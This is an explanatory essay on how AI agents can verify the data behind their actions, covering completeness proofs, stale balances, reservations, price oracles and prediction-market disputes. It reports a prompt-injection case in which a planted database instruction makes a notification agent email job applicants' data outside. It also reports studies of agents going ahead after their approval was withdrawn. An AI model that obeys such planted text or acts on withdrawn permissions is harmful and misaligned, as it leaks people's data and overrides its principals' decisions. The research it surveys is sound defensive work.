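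The company can show the whole list if it has only four entries. If it has a million, the company needs to show only the department's own invoices and the entry on each side of them, with about 20 hashes to prove each entry's position. If the department comes first or last, the start or end of the list serves as the boundary on that side, which is why the service signs the number of entries. The company can do all of this inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the supplier doesn't have to see any invoices.

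A related structure, the sparse Merkle tree, has a fixed place for every possible key, so an empty place proves that an entry doesn't exist. It suits questions about a single known item, such as whether invoice 17 exists, better than questions about a whole range, which suit a sorted tree. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025), an untested design for auditable AI answers, includes sparse Merkle trees among its terms.

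The verifier still relies on the service to sort the list correctly and to sign only one version. To help the company, the service could sign a second root for a list that omits invoice 17. Publishing each root where everyone can see it would make a second root easier to detect.

If no source commits to the full list, the company can prove that an invoice exists but not that no others do. Better cryptography on the company's side can't fix this. A proof that hides invoice 17 is identical to an honest proof from a month with no invoice 17, so the supplier can't accept one and reject the other. The log of what the agent read can't prove the list is complete either, because the agent may never have requested invoice 17.

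There are partial substitutes for proof that the records are complete. If the service numbers each department's invoices consecutively, a gap in the middle will show, but a missing last invoice won't. The supplier can also choose a policy under which hiding records only weakens the company's case, such as asking for proof of a deposit set aside for the pumps instead of proof that the department hasn't spent its budget.

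### When one agent relies on another

Labels can disappear when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, an orchestrator had the data summarised, and a notification agent sent the message. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

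The first two agents treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the orchestrator wrote the summary into its request, and the notification agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user. It sent the message to Julie and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, and every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark relied on it.

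The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. The first is a message for the receiving agent's planning model, which must not depend on any tool's output. The second is data from tools, which travels as variables that keep their labels. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

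A trading agent could receive an order's amount from a research agent in this way, with the label "order system" intact. That may be enough within one firm, but between firms the label is only the research agent's claim, so the trading agent should recheck the original evidence for any fact its policy depends on. Rechecking a signature takes far less time than a single call to a language model.

Mistakes add up when a chain of agents passes on a figure without rechecking it. If each agent passes it on correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the figure is still correct after five handovers about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

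The second agent can't always recheck the evidence. The signed record may contain data that the second agent isn't allowed to see, in which case the first agent can forward a zero-knowledge proof about the record instead. Some evidence, such as a web proof for which the supplier acted as notary, convinces only its first recipient.

If the first agent changed the data, the second agent needs evidence for both the original and the change. *AEX* (2026), a format for signed statements about the output of language-model services, uses separate tags for original output and later transformations, so a recipient can tell which one a statement covers. The tags show that the output was edited, but not whether the edit was faithful. The first agent can attach a proof to a fixed calculation, but for a free-form summary, fetching the original figure again is usually simpler than proving the summary faithful.

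With a certificate from Rhodes and Kang's system, the second agent can accept the validator's verdict without going through the whole record. It should also check the certificate's current status, because a company can revoke the certificate to stop it from authorizing further work, even though the old record still passes the validator's checks.

A judgment such as "this client is reliable" may have no original figure to recheck. The second agent then has to treat it as the first agent's opinion, label it with that agent's name, and use the policy to determine which agents' opinions count.

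## What stops verified data from going out of date?

A signature, web proof or attestation shows what a source reported at one moment, but the agent's action always comes later. Timestamps and expiry times limit how old the data can be. Ruling out a change altogether requires making the last check part of the action itself or keeping the record from changing until the action is complete.

### Thirty seconds between the balance and the order

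Suppose the accounting system signs its answers, and the company's agent again wants to order pumps for 9,600 euros:

| Time | Event | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The accounting system signs the balance | 12,000 euros |
| 12:00:02 | The supplier accepts a proof that the order fits the budget | 12,000 euros |
| 12:00:15 | A second agent spends 5,000 euros | 7,000 euros |
| 12:00:30 | The supplier finishes checking its stock and books the order | −2,600 euros |

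Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Nobody lied or broke in, and the balance was accurate when the accounting system signed it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state the problem formally. If *q* is the request, *c(t)* the context at time *t*, *t*ᵥ the time of verification and *t*ₑ the time of execution, then

Authorized(q, c(tᵥ)) = 1 does not imply Authorized(q, c(tₑ)) = 1

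The pump order for 9,600 is an example, since a balance of 12,000 would cover it but a balance of 7,000 would not. The paper adds that binding the context doesn't help here, because the proof remains valid after the real balance has changed.

Even a short delay between check and action can cause overspending when several agents share a budget. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. Two agents each want to transfer one credit, from different accounts. Both checks use the total of 9, so both transfers are allowed and the total reaches 11. In a larger test with room for 50 transfers, uncoordinated checks allowed about 80.

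### How often agents act on old data

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, carried out the first study of this flaw in agents built on language models. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, each with at least two tool calls, and labelled them by hand. A task counted as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it hadn't changed. This was true of 56 of the 66. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o:

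- *Prompt rewriting* rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- *State integrity monitoring* watches for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had identified in advance from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% in the plans the agent actually made.
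- *Tool fusing* combines two risky calls into one, so the model doesn't stop to think between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three together, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap between the check and the action shrank by 95%. These figures measure opportunities for harm, not actual harm, because nobody changed the data during the runs. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused calls as atomic, meaning nothing can come between the check and the action, but a gap of 0.07 seconds remains.

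As of July 2026, the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) listed only two papers on the problem, one of which concerns agents that use web browsers. For *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers changed the data during tests. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. All ten agents failed every test in which a price or another value changed.

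A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then gave one of the agents a program that monitored the page and stopped the action if anything changed. The failures disappeared in all 14 test cases. The program added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. It also stops the action for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement. Since it monitors only the page, it would miss a balance that changes on the server without the page refreshing.

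Newer models still act on outdated permissions, but the best ones respond well if somebody tells them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models tasks in which they could make a change only while an approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent went ahead anyway:

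| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. The column without a signal slightly overstates how badly the agents did, since many of the changes were invisible to them. But of the 14 changes an agent could have found by rereading the data, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed 9. A supplier therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to notice that a balance has changed.

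### What each remedy would have done

For the pump order, the remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | What it gives the supplier | Effect on the order at 12:00:30 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed timestamp | The age of the balance | None without an age limit | The source has to sign the time, and clocks have to agree |
| Nonce from the supplier | Evidence that the proof is new | None | An extra message, and no proofs in advance |
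| Short expiry | A limit on the balance's age | Stops it if the limit is under 30 seconds | Honest but slow orders fail |
| Repeated check at execution | A balance from just before the order | Stops it | A second query and a second proof |
| Lock or reservation | Money that stays available | The second agent can't spend the 5,000 euros, so the order is within budget | Other purchases wait or fail |

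### Timestamps and expiry

If the source signs the time along with the balance, the supplier can reject anything older than some limit Δ. How much risk remains depends on how often the balance changes. If changes come at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one change within Δ seconds is

1 − e^(−λΔ)

If a department makes ten purchases in an eight-hour day, the chance of a change within 30 seconds is about 1%. If its agents make one purchase a minute, the chance is about 39%. An expiry time that is strict for one department can therefore be useless for another.

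A very short limit also excludes slow proofs. A 30-second limit would reject every proof from the Binding Agent ID prototype. If a manager has to approve the order, the balance may be hours old by the time they respond.

If a system counts changes, nobody has to guess a suitable time limit. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a counter goes up by one whenever an agent's authority changes, and the system rejects any authorization that carries an old number. An accounting system could number its balances in the same way. But the supplier would need a connection to the accounting system when it books the order, to get the current number.

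### Why a new nonce can accompany an old balance

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define freshness with two conditions. The gateway must not have seen the nonce *n* before, and the timestamp *t* must lie within an allowed window:

n ∉ N and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

Here *N* is the set of nonces already used. Neither condition depends on the context, so a prover with last month's signed balance can ask the supplier for a new nonce, put the current time on the request and make a new proof that meets both conditions.

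The nonce can say something about the data if the source signs it too. The supplier sends *n* to the agent, the agent passes it on with its question *q*, and the accounting system returns the balance *v* with

σ = Sign(sk, (q, v, t, n))

If the supplier chose *n* at random at 12:00:00, the accounting system can't have signed this answer earlier. The supplier doesn't have to trust the accounting system's clock. But the accounting system has to be online and accept nonces, and the company can no longer prepare proofs in advance. The accounting system might read the balance from a copy that it refreshes once an hour, and then the signature is newer than the balance. Even a balance that was correct at 12:00:00 doesn't rule out the purchase at 12:00:15.

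### A grace period for old policies

The draft standard ERC-8354 lets designers trade freshness for availability, though for the policy, not the context. When an organisation changes its secret rules, the registry gets a new *policy root*, a value that commits to the new rules. Other blockchains keep copies of this root that may be out of date, so the draft includes a setting called *maxRootAge*, the number of seconds a replaced root remains acceptable.

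If the grace period is zero, agents on the other blockchains can't act until their copy is up to date. If it is one hour, which Fatonie and colleagues use in their tests, an action that the organisation has just forbidden may still go through for another hour. They advise organisations with potentially hostile agents to keep the period shorter than the time between blocks on the slowest blockchain. In an emergency, an organisation can revoke everything without a grace period, but this stops all its agents, not just those affected by a bad rule.

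Each verdict also has its own expiry time, with a similar trade-off. A long expiry time lets agents continue when the policy software is offline, but it also keeps withdrawn permissions usable for longer. Fatonie and colleagues write that no configuration avoids both interruptions to agents and the use of withdrawn permissions.

Neither setting limits the age of the context, so the Guard would still accept a new verdict that rests on last month's risk score. The draft does eliminate the delay between acceptance and action, because the Guard checks the proof in the same blockchain transaction that carries out the action. In the pump example, that would remove the gap between 12:00:02 and 12:00:30, but it would not help if the balance had changed before the proof arrived.

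### Checking again at the moment of action

*AID-Guard* (2026), a system for delegated permissions, checks changeable facts at three stages, and no earlier success excuses a later check. What the last check compares, and whether anything can happen between it and the action, makes a large difference. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several kinds of check on a PostgreSQL database with sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. They forced a change into the gap between check and action whenever there was one. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others were harmless:

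| Check | Unsafe actions | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| A separate check just before the action | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| The record's version number hasn't changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| The required conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| A lock on the record during check and action | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
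| Conditions in the database, permission in another system | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check did no better than having no check because the forced change always came right after it. When changes arrived at random times, the check let through at most 0.2% unsafe actions. So it is decent protection against accidents, but weak against someone who can time the change.

Comparing version numbers blocks many actions needlessly. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in the department's record, the version changes but the balance doesn't. It is better to check again whether the balance still covers the 9,600 euros, but this only works for conditions somebody has written down. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, and the check missed all five.

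If a system compares versions, the version number should come from the software that read the record rather than the model. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had been given, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record.

The median check took less than a millisecond. Repeating the check takes longer for the pump order because the supplier can't see the balance, so the agent has to fetch a newly signed balance and make another proof. The balance can also change while the messages travel between the companies. The last row of the table is a similar case, where the permission is in a different system from the action.

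An agent may also retry an action after a refusal. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, small models repeated an unsafe action 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and then read a possibly outdated copy. The rate was 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was.

### Locking the record or reserving the money

With a lock, the accounting system would let nobody else spend from the budget between 12:00:00 and 12:00:30. This prevents the problem, but the department's other purchases would have to wait. A single lock for the whole company would make every department wait. Peng and Wu tested 16 separate budgets, with each operation taking 10 milliseconds. A single lock allowed 52.7 operations per second, and one lock per budget allowed 86.4. When the operations themselves took almost no time, the single lock was slightly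 faster because it took less work to manage.

A reservation is usually better for money. At 12:00:00, the accounting system sets aside 9,600 euros for the pumps and leaves 2,400 for everyone else. It refuses the second agent's purchase at 12:00:15, and the pump order goes through at 12:00:30. The proof can then refer to the reservation, which other purchases don't affect.

Reservations are especially useful when a person has to approve an action. Peng and Wu simulated approvals that took one second while other agents competed for the same budgets. Every approved action succeeded with reservations, but every one failed when the system only checked again after approval, because a competitor had already used the money. However, coordinating the reservations slowed unrelated transfers. With 64 teams, 12.4% of these transfers finished during that second, compared with 18.0% when the system only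 checked again.

A reservation also needs an expiry time, or a cancelled order would tie up the money forever. Until it expires, a reservation may remain usable even after the permission for it is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro proved a limit for single-use reservations that one service issues and another redeems. If a reservation is valid for τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, nobody can use it more than τ + 2ε seconds after it is issued. With a 60-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the supplier could therefore book the order up to 62 seconds after the reservation was issued, even if the company had since withdrawn its approval.

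The company and the supplier also have to agree on what happened if a message gets lost. Peng and Wu point out that many outside services can't take part in a database transaction. They suggest reserving the money, contacting the service, and spending or releasing the money once the outcome is clear, but they haven't built this.

Some facts can't be reserved. An exchange won't freeze a share price while a trading agent makes its proof. The firm can instead use a short expiry time and leave a margin in the rule. For example, if a price rarely moves more than 2% in 30 seconds, the rule could require the order to stay within the cap even if the price rose by 2%.

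## What if the authenticated source is itself wrong?

A signature, web proof or attestation shows which source a figure came from, but not whether the figure is correct. In November 2025, some users of Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, lost their stakes because a source was wrong. They had bet on whether Russia would capture an intersection in the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month, and Polymarket settled such bets with an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance, the bet paid out, and the advance then vanished from the map. According to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*, the bet had attracted more than $1.3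 million in trades, and some winners reportedly made returns of up to 33,000%.

ISW (2025) called the edit to its map unauthorized and apologised. Checking the map's origin would not have caught the false advance, because it appeared on ISW's real website. An origin check would also miss the error when an order system values the client's shares at $29.40 each instead of $50.

### Asking several sources

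The usual remedy is to use more than one source. In an *oracle network*, several computers, called nodes, each fetch a figure, and a program combines their reports into one. *DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) explains why the median, the middle value of the sorted reports, is a good way to combine them.

Suppose that four honest nodes report a price of 99, 100, 101 and 102 dollars, and three dishonest ones report 1,000. In order, the reports are

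99, 100, 101, 102, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000

The median is 102, a price that an honest node reported. The mean is 486, and a single dishonest node could push it arbitrarily high by reporting a large enough number.

The median is safe whenever fewer than half of the reports are false. Take 2f + 1 reports, of which at most f are false. If the median were higher than every honest report, then the median and the f reports after it would all have to be false. That makes f + 1 false reports, one more than there are. The same argument rules out a median below every honest report, so

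lowest honest report ≤ median ≤ highest honest report

This guarantees a range, not the best estimate. Without the three liars, the median would have been $100.50, so they moved it by $1.50. How much that matters depends on how far apart the honest reports are. Chakka and colleagues simulated a network with bitcoin prices from seven exchanges over 30 days that included the collapse of the exchange FTX. The average price was about $19,605, and in 99% of rounds a majority of the reports were within $53 of one another.

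Some nodes may also fail to answer, and a dishonest node that stays silent looks the same as an honest node with a slow connection. If up to f nodes may be dishonest, the network can rely only on the others to report. It therefore usually has 3f + 1 nodes and takes the median of the first 2f + 1 reports. For example, a network needs ten nodes to tolerate three dishonest ones.

A conformance proof can use the same method. Suppose that five price services sign their prices for the client's shares, and two of them are wrong:

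29.40, 29.40, 49.90, 50.00, 50.10

The prover shows that it has a valid signature from each service and multiplies the median by the 250,000 shares. The result is $12.475 million, which correctly puts the order over the $10 million cap even though two of the prices are wrong. The risk agent has to name the five services in advance. Otherwise the prover could query twenty and present the five with the lowest prices.

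### Reporters that copy from one another

The median doesn't protect against a wrong source if most of the nodes get their figure from it. Chakka and colleagues count an observation as honest only if both the node and its data source are. If seven honest nodes copy their price from one data vendor that wrongly reports 1,000 dollars, all seven observations are false and the median is 1,000.

If each report is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least four of seven are wrong at once is about 1 in 5,000. If all seven come from one vendor, the chance is 1 in 20, the same as with a single report. Seven identical prices may even look more convincing than seven slightly different ones.

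A verifier therefore has to find out where each service gets its data, which may be hard if the services treat their suppliers as a business secret. It also has to know who runs the nodes. As Caldarelli notes in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, an early Bitcoin project called Orisi used several reporters so that no single one could manipulate the result. But the reporters were anonymous, so one person could have posed as many of them (a Sybil attack).

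Many facts inside a company have no second source to check against. For example, only the accounting system tracks the maintenance department's remaining budget. If a clerk forgets to enter an invoice for 10,000 euros, the company's bank can't correct the figure, because it has no record of unpaid invoices. The firm that sent the invoice knows about it, but the pump supplier can't tell which firm to ask.

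### Deposits and disputes

Reporters may also lie because somebody pays them to. Some oracle networks therefore require a deposit, which the reporter loses for a false answer. Polymarket settles many of its bets through one of these, UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* describes its procedure:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a deposit.
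2. Anyone can dispute the answer during a waiting period of two hours to two days. If nobody does, it stands. Only about 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute.
3. After a dispute, the holders of UMA's own digital token vote. They commit to their votes before revealing them, so they can't copy one another. This takes two to four days.
4. Voters who chose the wrong answer lose some of their tokens.

Whether a deposit deters a liar depends on the chance of getting caught. Let *G* be what a lie earns, *D* the deposit, and *p* the probability that somebody disputes the lie successfully. On average, lying pays if

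(1 − p)G > pD

Deterring a lie worth $1 million takes a deposit of $250,000 if people catch 80% of lies, and $4 million if they catch only 20%.

The vote needs protection too. UMA's designers want buying control of a vote to cost more than the buyer could gain from it. But the possible gain depends on how much people have bet, which can grow while the voting tokens lose value. Somebody who controlled the vote could also decide several disputes at once, so the cost has to exceed the combined gain. A person who already owns many tokens doesn't have to buy them. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, warn that a few holders could decide outcomes if they have most of the voting power or if few others take part. They put the trading volume of disputed Polymarket bets at about $972 million.

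Another weakness is that the vote determines which answer counts as wrong. Voters lose tokens for disagreeing with the majority, so a voter who expects the majority to choose a wrong answer has a reason to choose it too.

Disputes would help little with the pump order, because the supplier can't wait two days for every proof and nobody outside the company can see the budget to dispute it. The company could instead put up a deposit that the supplier receives if a later audit finds the budget was false. The deposit wouldn't prevent the bad order, but it would pay for some of the damage.

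### True reports of a manipulated price

Deposits also don't help when every reporter tells the truth about a price that somebody has manipulated. In the best-known case, from October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg bet that the thinly traded token of a platform called Mango Markets would rise, then bought so much of it that its price multiplied within minutes. The platform's price oracles correctly reported the exchange prices. Eisenberg used his paper profit as security to borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies from the platform, and later returned about $67 million. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but a judge threw out the verdict the following year.

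*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found the same trick repeated many times on a smaller scale. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a bet on whether bitcoin's price would rise over a five-minute window. Chainlink, the largest oracle company, supplied the price as an average across major exchanges. A trader who held one side of the bet could buy or sell bitcoin on an exchange in the last few seconds to push that average above or below its starting level.

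After the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance, the largest exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The price then partly reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests the orders didn't reflect real news. Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When one side's market odds were at least 90% just before the end, that side normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when late trading pushed the price against it.

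They identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that profited in these windows. Together the accounts made $8.2 million in two months and roughly broke even the rest of the time. Small traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers picked out the accounts by their profits and could not observe intentions. The most obvious innocent explanation, that dealers were trading bitcoin to offset the risk of their bets, fits many of the pushes poorly because they came when one side had almost won and a dealer had hardly any risk left to offset.

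Changing the question stopped most of the manipulation. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the bet on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the result by only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, compared with $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

Such an average also reacts more slowly to real changes. Suppose a share rises from $50 to $52 and stays there, and ten seconds later an agent proves the value of an order for 195,000 shares. At the current price the order is worth $10.14 million, which is over the cap. The 60-second average is only $50.33, which puts the order at about $9.8 million. Caldarelli makes the related point that an unusual price is not necessarily wrong. A firm that uses averages to guard against manipulation should therefore set the cap a little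 lower.

### A vote about what the question meant

A correct and undisputed record can still lead to a contested answer. Polymarket bettors wagered on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but filed the official notice on 1 June. Somebody had already proposed the answer "No". After a dispute, the bet settled as "No" again, and some token holders argued that the announcement had come after the deadline.

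Two users who had bet on "Yes" sued Polymarket on 3 July, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*. Their complaint states that Strategy's official filings were the designated source for the bet, and alleges that Polymarket later posted a clarification that changed the question from whether Strategy sold bitcoin by 31 May to whether anyone had publicly confirmed a sale by then. They want the one dollar per share that "Yes" would have paid, plus damages. Polymarket had not publicly responded when The Defiant published its report.

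If the complaint describes the question correctly, the answer should have been "Yes". Better evidence would not have changed the vote, because both sides accepted that the sale had happened. The question needed two deadlines, one for the sale and one for the evidence. A budget policy that refers to "spending up to 31 May" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean invoices dated by 31 May or invoices entered by then, and the two totals differ if the clerk is a week behind.

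### Can AI models judge the facts?

A median works for prices, but many facts appear only in news reports and official documents that somebody has to read. AI models can read them much faster than a panel of voters can. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports a test of this approach for Chainlink on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket bets with a trading volume above $100,000. The system, built on GPT-4o, rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected complete web pages through a search service, and then reasoned from those pages to an answer.

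The system's answers matched Polymarket's in 89.3% of cases, which leaves about 178 errors. It got 99.7% right in sports, where official results are easy to find, but only 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics. It had particular trouble with questions that involved counting or the order of events, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about a certain cryptocurrency more than three times in March. Chainlink, which sells oracle services, ran the test itself. Vass and colleagues also don't mention excluding web pages that reported how a bet had settled, so some questions may have been easier than they look.

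*Design and Evaluation*, from May 2026, is a newer and more careful test. It used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and limited the evidence to pages published no later than a day after each question's settlement date. Three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, read the same pages. The best single model answered 82.42% of the questions correctly, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised that to 83.43%. Always answering "No" would have scored 59%.

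The vote added so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 91% of the time. Here the correlation between their errors was between 0.53 and 0.69. Nodes that copy from one vendor have the same problem, since the models read the same pages and had probably learned from much of the same text. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because some that had been right switched to wrong answers that others gave confidently.

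The models' agreement was still useful for sorting the questions. All three gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. A system could settle those questions automatically and send the rest to people. About a dozen of the roughly 560 automatic answers would still be wrong, which may be acceptable for small bets but not for large payments. None of the three was a leading model at the time, and current models would probably do better.

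Wen and colleagues tested only hard cases, 259 Polymarket bets that had been disputed. They asked five models with web search to settle each bet using only information from before the final vote. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's voters 89.58% of the time, and the worst agreed 71.43% of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that settled a bet correctly would be marked wrong if the voters had settled it incorrectly.

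Caldarelli argues that AI can't solve the oracle problem, however good the models become, because a model depends on its inputs like any other oracle. A model can help choose sources and flag suspicious values, such as a share price of $29.40 when the share had traded near $50 all week, but it has no independent access to the world. A model that read ISW's map on the night of the false edit would have found a Russian advance. It might have flagged the advance if no news report mentioned one, but news reports can also be late or wrong.

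This seems right, but it also applies to people. A human judge in Washington couldn't see the intersection in Myrnohrad either. In practice, a model should be judged by whether it makes fewer mistakes than the alternative at the same price, and for sports results it may already do so.

### Facts that no database holds

Some questions can't be settled by any record. One Polymarket bet, with over $200 million in trades, asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people disagreed about whether that was a suit. UMA's voters decided it wasn't. In June 2026, a $345 million bet on peace with Iran ran into a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).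 More data would not have helped in either case, because everyone could already see the jacket and read the agreement.

Agents will face many small judgements of this kind. *The Oracle Problem in Autonomous Agent Commerce* gives the example of an agent paying another agent one cent for a translation. A human review would cost more than the translation itself. The paper proposes that ordinary programs check whatever they can, which might include whether the text is in the right language and has all its paragraphs. Competing agents would then judge the quality and stake their reputations on the verdict. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't need the paper's appeal to theorems by Gödel and Tarski about the limits of formal systems, which have little to do with whether a translation is good. Somebody also still has to decide which judges were wrong before any of them can lose reputation.

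Physical conditions raise a different problem, because there is a right answer but somebody has to inspect the goods to find it. Suppose the company's policy lets its agent pay for the pumps only once they have arrived in working order. The warehouse database can show that an employee recorded a delivery, but not that the pumps run. A sensor can sign its measurements, but it measures only the place where it is. If a driver keeps a shipment's temperature sensor in a cool box while the medicines sit in the sun, the medicines will spoil even though every signed reading is authentic and accurate.

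For such facts, the best available evidence is often a signed statement from a named inspector or laboratory. The cryptography is the same as for any other signature, but the signer has examined the thing itself and can be penalized for lying. A laboratory that signs false results can lose its clients and its accreditation, and the company may be able to sue it. Caldarelli compares this to a university's digital signature on a diploma. The signature doesn't prove that the student passed, but people accept it because a well-known university has little reason to issue false diplomas.

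A named source can also correct itself. After the false edit, ISW began adding notes to its map to show whether the day's changes are still under way or final, so a betting site or a policy could accept only the final version. But a correction helps only if the action can wait for it or be reversed. The bettors in November had received their money before ISW published its apology.

A signed statement is easier to test if it reports specific observations rather than an opinion. An inspector can defend the opinion "The pumps are in good condition" after almost any failure. But the inspector knows whether "I ran each of the eight pumps for ten minutes on 3 May, and none leaked" is true, and a court could test it. A policy that requires this kind of statement is also easier for a machine to check, because the number of pumps, the duration and the date can each have their own field. The company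 then has to decide whether ten minutes without a leak is enough to justify the payment.

The signer's independence also matters. If the supplier chooses and pays the inspector, the inspector has a reason to overlook a small leak. Two inspectors who read the same test log can both repeat its errors, just as two nodes that copy from one vendor can, so a second opinion is much more useful if the second inspector runs the pumps again.
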